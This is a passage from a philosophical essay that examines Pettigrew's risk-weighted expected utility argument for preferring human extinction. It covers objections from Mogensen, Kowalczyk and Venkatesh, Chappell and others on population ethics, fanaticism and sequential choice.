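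Nebel's case also weakens Pettigrew's comparison with expected utility. When a fixed group of people are all risk-neutral and agree on the probabilities, their expected utilities add up to the expected total utility, so maximising that expected total never goes against a preference they all share. The longtermist's rule goes against the preference Ann and Bob share only because Bob is risk-averse.

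### What respect for risk attitudes requires

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, develops this conflict into an objection to the whole argument. He first distinguishes two ways of choosing for a group. One is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. The other is to work out how good each option is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then combine the results.

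Mogensen then asks which method respect for others supports. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets and two recipients, Afryea and Beom-seok, who get the same welfare from the same amount of money and share one risk-averse attitude. Their winnings, in millions of dollars, are:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble E: Afryea, Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
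| 100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Gambles E and F divide the four Allais lotteries between two people. F gives Afryea a million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million. Both have the usual Allais preferences, so each prefers their lottery in F to their lottery in E. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F produce the same winnings and the same total welfare. Pettigrew's method therefore ranks them equally for every risk function.

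Buchak justified her principle by saying that we should take only risks that no one could reasonably reject. Mogensen argues that this idea clearly favours F, and so supports the method that starts with each person's own prospects. But a consequentialist can't adopt that method, because E and F are certain to produce equally good outcomes. The reason for choosing F must be something other than how good its outcome is, such as a duty to treat other people's wills as authoritative in matters that concern them.

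Pettigrew answered an earlier draft in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He says we must first justify to others the risk function we use, and only secondarily the choice that follows from it. Utilitarianism leaves open which attitude to risk to use, as well as which probabilities to use when two reasonable people start from different ones. Deferring to the people affected settles the attitude to risk without adding anything to the list of goods. Pettigrew accepts that this may lead to an option that everyone rejects. In his example, two risk-averse people, Asa and Bea, face a choice between 2 units each for certain and a gamble that gives 5 to one and nothing to the other. They both want the certain 2, but the gamble has the higher total. He would tell them that they were solving a different problem, since each was thinking of her own welfare and he was thinking of the total.

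In the published paper, Mogensen replies that the gap doesn't create a duty. If the pursuit of good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it favours no particular risk function, then morality favours none either. A requirement to use other people's attitudes would have to rest on something besides good outcomes. Someone who chose E also couldn't defend herself to Afryea and Beom-seok by saying she had used their shared risk function, since any other function would have permitted the same choice.

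This is a serious problem for the second argument, because Pettigrew directed it at consequentialists. The problem doesn't affect the first argument, since that one uses the donor's own attitude to risk.

### People who may never exist

Pettigrew could try to rebuild his argument on the method that starts with individual prospects, but Mogensen next shows that this method fails when an option affects who will exist. Calculating an option's REU for Afryea requires her welfare in every possible outcome. If she doesn't exist in some of them, she has no welfare there, so her REU is undefined, as is any sum that includes it. The same is true of almost everyone who might live in the long happy or long miserable future.

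One repair Mogensen considers is to count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have almost no bearing on the far future. Another is to set the welfare of someone who never exists at zero. Mogensen finds this as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature, though some philosophers accept it.

The third repair is more elaborate. For each possible population, it calculates how good the option is for each member, on the assumption that this population will exist, and adds up the results. It then applies REU again, treating the populations as if they were outcomes. Mogensen tests this with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. There are three equally likely states, and everyone has k = 2:

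| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist in gamble G; 1 in gamble H |

H differs from G only by adding a life worth living, so H should not be worse. In G, each state has its own population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the REU is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. In H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the procedure treats them as one event. Given that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These values add up to 5.25, so H scores 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56. The procedure ranks H below G because it applies risk aversion twice to the same uncertainty.

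Mogensen says he knows of no way to combine people's prospects that both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies, though he doesn't prove that none exists. Pettigrew's method still gives an answer when the population varies, because each outcome has a definite total. But on Mogensen's account, respect for others gives no reason to use that method.

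Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a different problem, which also affects Pettigrew's method. Our choices can determine both which people exist in the future and what attitudes to risk they have. In their case "Earlier or Later?", someone can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up risk-seeking.

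Suppose the very happy life is worth 60, the very unhappy one −40 and the satisfactory one 10. By the cautious child's standards, with k = 2, the gamble is worth −40 + 100 × 1/4 = −15, so the parent should have waited. By the bold child's standards, with k = 0.5, the gamble is worth about 31, so she should not have waited. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she chose wrongly, even though the bold child is certain to be satisfied with life.

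Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the natural solution, which is to judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce. Under that solution, the parent should wait, because the early child scores −15 and the later one 10. They give a second case in which both children face the same even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. One would grow up in a pleasant suburb and become cautious, and the other would grow up in a slightly less pleasant city centre and become bold. If the suburb adds 1 to each outcome, the suburban child's prospects score −14 and the city child's 31. Under the same solution, the parent should move to the city, although life there is worse for the child in both outcomes.

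Pettigrew hoped to avoid part of this problem by noting that if every possible population would reject a risk, we should reject it too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that all the possible populations would agree, and they point out that the same problem arises even if the populations differ only in how cautious they are. In the city and suburb case, a city child with k = 1.5 would still score about −5, which is better than −14.

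One possible solution is to combine the attitudes of all the possible people into a single risk function and use it for every option. The parent would then always choose the suburb and would have one stable answer about when to have the child. But the function would also count the attitudes of people who will never exist, and it is hard to see why the parent would owe them a justification.

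## Whether the rule is sound, and whether it avoids fanaticism

Both of Pettigrew's arguments use REU, so a good reason to reject that rule would defeat both. REU gives critics of longtermism less help than they might expect. They might hope to keep it because a risk-averse rule seems likely to stop tiny chances of vast goods from determining what people do.

### How much a tiny chance is worth

Philosophers call the problem fanaticism. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that a chance of getting it with that probability is better than the sure good. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* discusses a standard illustration, Dyson's Wager. A donor can save one life for certain, or pay for research that will almost certainly fail but would create an enormous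 number of blissful lives if it succeeded. If value has no upper limit, someone who maximises expected value must pay for the research once the number of lives is high enough.

Someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) will also give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. She values a chance p of a prize at R(p) times the prize's value, and R(p) is above zero whenever p is. Risk aversion only makes the required prize larger. When p = 10^-10, the prize must be worth more than 10^10 times the sure good for an expected-utility maximiser, and more than 10^15 times for an REU maximiser with R(p) = p^1.5.

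That is a big difference, but longtermists work with big numbers. A one-in-10^16 chance of 10^24 future lives, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, is worth 100 million lives in expectation but only one life at k = 1.5. If the chance rises to one in 10^12, it is worth a million lives even at k = 1.5.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) why fanaticism is hard to escape. A person might be offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize ten times larger but cuts the chance of winning it by a thousandth of its current value. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after about 23,000 of them the chance is down to one in ten billion. To avoid this outcome, the person must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a negligible extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Someone with R(x)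 = x^k accepts every trade unless k is above about 2,300.

Risk aversion reduces the weight of remote prizes but increases that of remote disasters. A 10^-10 chance of disaster has a weight of 1 − (1 − 10^-10)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-10, which is one and a half times its ordinary weight. An equally remote prize has a weight of 10^-15, so it would have to be 150,000 times as large as the disaster to balance it. This ratio grows without limit as the chances shrink. Pettigrew does not discuss fanaticism by name, but his donor's preoccupation with a one-in-ten-million chance of misery is an example of the extra weight given to remote disasters.

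Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes a similar asymmetry when expected utility theory represents risk aversion by a curved utility function. Risk aversion limits how much very unlikely goods count, but limiting how much very unlikely evils count requires risk-seeking. In REU with R(x) = x^k, even risk-seeking does little to reduce the weight of very unlikely evils. At k = 0.5, the weight of the disaster only halves, while the weight of the prize rises from 10^-10 to 10^-5.

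REU also does not always discount longtermist projects. A donation usually adds a little to the probability of an outcome that was already possible, and the discount depends on how large that probability is. In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund adds about 10^-10 to a probability of 10^-5. At k = 1.5, this raises the weight REU gives the happy future by about 4.7 × 10^-13, some 210 times less than in expected utility. If the happy future already had a probability of one half, the same donation would add about 1.06 × 10^-10, slightly more than in expected utility. A risk-averse person who is already optimistic can therefore be as willing as an expected utility maximiser to spend a large sum on making the happy future more probable by one in ten billion.

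### Ignoring remote chances or limiting utility

Baker poses a dilemma for defenders of REU. If the risk function gives every positive probability some weight, fanaticism remains. If it reduces small enough probabilities to zero, it faces the objections to ignoring small probabilities, a policy d'Alembert and Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. Yoaav Isaacs points out that a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of one penny would have to be treated as a sure penny. Baker also cites Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel. Kosonen argues that someone who ignores small probabilities must either choose options that are plainly worse than others or accept a series of trades that is certain to lose money. Cibinel argues that the policy either leaves some fanaticism in place or produces cyclical preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

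Buchak requires R to be strictly increasing, which rules out a policy of ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But that policy would reverse Pettigrew's result. With any threshold between one in ten million and one in a hundred, the donor would ignore the long miserable future and rank the Happy Future Fund first. Isaacs's objection would then apply on an enormous scale, because the donor would be disregarding a small chance of a billion years of agony.

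Another remedy is to put limits on utility, so that beyond some point further good or harm makes no difference. Baker observes that this is compatible with REU, although Buchak worries that it is ad hoc. At k = 1.5, limits of plus and minus 10^18 utiles are enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. But 10^18 utiles is what ten billion people would enjoy in a hundred million years of bliss, so the donor would have to regard a hundred million years of universal misery as no better than a billion years of it. Baker also quotes an objection by Bradley Monton that a total utilitarian can hardly dispute: one can always imagine more orphans who need help, and the well-being of each extra one matters as much as that of the others.

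A donor can also be risk-averse about the difference she makes, rather than about how well the world goes overall. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* models several types of risk aversion to compare work on catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. The choice between types matters a great deal in Pettigrew's example. Suppose the donor has k = 1.5 and applies her risk function to the gains and losses her own money might cause. The Happy Future Fund has a 10^-12 chance of replacing extinction with the long miserable future, which counts for −15 million utiles, while its 10^-10 chance of producing the long happy future counts for only 10,000. The Quiet End Foundation does far worse, at about −1.5 billion, because it might prevent the long happy future. She should then avoid both charities and pay for children's medicine.

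Many people would welcome that answer, but this form of caution can make a donor refuse plain improvements. Suppose the world will contain 10 utiles if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, and she can change this to 1 if heads and 11 if tails. Her intervention would improve both the worst result and the best one without changing their chances. But if she considers only the difference she makes, she faces an even chance of losing 9 or gaining 11, which is worth about −1.9 at k = 1.5, so she would decline. Pettigrew avoids this problem by applying REU to the total value of the world.

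### The conclusion as a refutation of the rule

In the January 2022 version, Pettigrew accepts that some people will take his result as a *reductio ad absurdum* of Buchak's theory. The philosopher Richard Chappell argued for this reading in a comment on the forum version. He understood the main reason to accept the theory to be that it captures how ordinary cautious people respond to risk. But he thought an ordinary person would think you were insane if you asked her whether to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a dystopian future, when a wonderful one was much more likely. He concluded that there must be a better way to represent ordinary caution.

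His question is a fair test of the model. At k = 1.5, humanity's present prospects have an REU of about −1.1 trillion utiles, while extinction has a value of 10,000. A donor with this attitude to risk should therefore choose certain, painless extinction if she could, rather than just raise its probability slightly.

Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory is also unintuitive about the far future, since most people would rather save a million lives now than raise the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14. On his own figures, however, that increase is worth only 100,000 life-years, so expected utility theory would also favor saving the million lives. His point would hold for an increase of one in 10^11. He also suggested that people might recoil from the conclusion because they aren't total hedonist utilitarians, in which case their reaction is no evidence against REU.

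Chappell replied to the first answer that expected utility theory doesn't rest on intuition alone, so a counterintuitive result counts less against it than against REU. But REU doesn't rest on intuition alone either, because Buchak offers a theoretical argument for it, as Pettigrew pointed out to another commenter. Still, the intuitive appeal of choices like Sheila's is a large part of Pettigrew's own case.

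Chappell replied to the second answer that the argument needs only the premise that the worst futures are as bad as the best are good. He couldn't imagine many people rejecting the argument by saying that a billion years of suffering isn't so bad. However, the verdict also depends on the model giving the middling future a low value, and ordinary people might well reject that value. If they valued this future at 1.3 trillion utiles instead of 100 billion, humanity's prospects would have a positive REU at k = 1.5. So Pettigrew may be right that the reaction is partly about axiology.

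Giving up REU doesn't necessarily avoid the verdict either, because an expected-utility maximiser can reach it if extra happiness adds less and less to her utility while suffering counts in full. With Pettigrew's probabilities, this happens once she values the long happy future at less than about 0.9% of the pleasure it contains. Anyone who treats the result as a refutation therefore has to reject strong caution about great goods in general, whichever theory represents it.

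### A sure 98 instead of a sure 100

A more traditional objection is that REU can lead a person to choose badly across several decisions. Pettigrew discusses it in the January version, where Sheila is a birdwatcher choosing between nature reserves. She makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday, and thinks it equally likely that the winter migration has or hasn't started. The number of new species she would see depends on this:

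| Option | Migration has started | Migration hasn't started |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, safe reserve | 49 | 49 |
| Monday, risky reserve | 0 | 100 |
| Tuesday, safe reserve | 49 | 49 |
| Tuesday, risky reserve | 100 | 0 |

If Sheila is risk-averse enough to prefer a sure 49 new species to an even chance of 100, she will choose the safe reserve both times and see 98. If she had chosen the two risky reserves, she would have seen 100, whatever the birds did. An expected-utility maximiser would not make the mistake of choosing the safe reserve both times.

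Pettigrew's reply depends on whether Sheila knows on Monday about Tuesday's choice. If she doesn't, he sees nothing especially troubling in the result, because expected utility theory can also produce a pair of choices that is certain to do worse than another pair. This can happen when someone accepts one bet, learns something that changes her probabilities, and then accepts a second bet.

If she does know, she can work backwards. If she chooses the safe option on Monday, Tuesday's options will be a sure 98 or an even chance of 49 or 149, and she will choose the safe option again. If she chooses the risky reserve on Monday, Tuesday's options will be a sure 100 or an even chance of 49 or 149, and she will choose the risky reserve again to get the sure 100. Monday's decision is therefore between 98 and 100, and she chooses the risky reserve. Decision theorists call this way of planning sophisticated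 choice.

The reply works here because the two gambles cancel out and Sheila counts both days together. Counting choices together can reduce caution even when gambles don't cancel. Suppose someone with k = 2 must choose in advance between taking a sure 49 every time and tossing a fair coin for 100 every time. With one toss, the gamble is worth only 25 to her. With more than about 800 independent tosses, the total is predictable enough that she prefers to gamble. A donor who makes many small, separate choices should therefore act almost as if she were risk-neutral. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because humanity has only one future and successive donations all affect it.

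Pettigrew left the birdwatching sequence out of the August 2022 revision. He had once taken the other side in the wider dispute. According to Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), he and Rachael Briggs had both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and he had added that expected utility theory could capture the preferences of people who follow REU.

That earlier position would block the argument for extinction. Defenders of expected utility handle the Allais choices by redescribing the outcomes, but this wouldn't help a cautious donor, because the axiology has already fixed the utilities. A donor who must maximise expected utility with those utilities has to support the Happy Future Fund.

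Buchak answered that these arguments fail, though she granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Briggs objected that people who use REU lose a valuable way to simplify their decisions. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore any possibility in which her options lead to the same result, but someone who uses REU can't, because those possibilities affect how the remaining outcomes rank and so how much weight they get. This is a serious practical burden for a donor, because she needs to know how likely each future already is as well as how much her money would change that likelihood.

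### The fate of two planets

Planning ahead does not remove every odd result. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that humanity can decide the fate of two planets, its own and a nearby one where another civilisation will emerge. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0.

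With k = 2, letting a civilisation continue on one planet is worth −100 + 200 × 0.7², or −2. An empty planet is better, so humanity should end itself at some point. It can do so now, leaving the other planet to chance, or it can wait to see whether technology will let it reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there. There is a 50% chance that the technology is feasible, in which case humanity will leave both planets empty. Otherwise, it will end only itself.

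Extinction now has an REU of −2, the value of the gamble on the other planet. Waiting leads to a dystopia there with a probability of 15%, two empty planets with a probability of 50%, and a utopia there with a probability of 35%. Its REU is

(1 − 0.85²) × (−100) + (0.85² − 0.35²) × 0 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

Under the rule, humanity should therefore end itself at once, even though waiting could only give it the power to prevent a gamble it considers unacceptable. Waiting amounts to a coin toss between a prospect worth −2 and an outcome worth 0, yet it scores far below both because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Adding the chance of two empty planets reduces the utopia's weight from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the dystopia's only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

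Only some degrees of caution produce this result. Below k ≈ 1.94, the gamble is better than extinction. Above k ≈ 3.3, humanity should wait, because the lower chance of dystopia then outweighs everything else. Buchak's limit for reasonable caution, about 2.6, falls between these values.

Philosophers already knew that REU can lead people to turn down free information. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information can be misleading. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this defence doesn't apply to the two planets, since waiting for a new ability carries no risk of being misled. They leave open whether the case is a strong reason to abandon REU.

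It also weakens a natural reply to Pettigrew, that humanity should survive for now because later generations will know more about their prospects and have more power to prevent disasters. Someone who wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait for that power, and could also use it on other planets. Under REU, a donor has to calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, and a moderately risk-averse donor can conclude that it is better to end humanity immediately.
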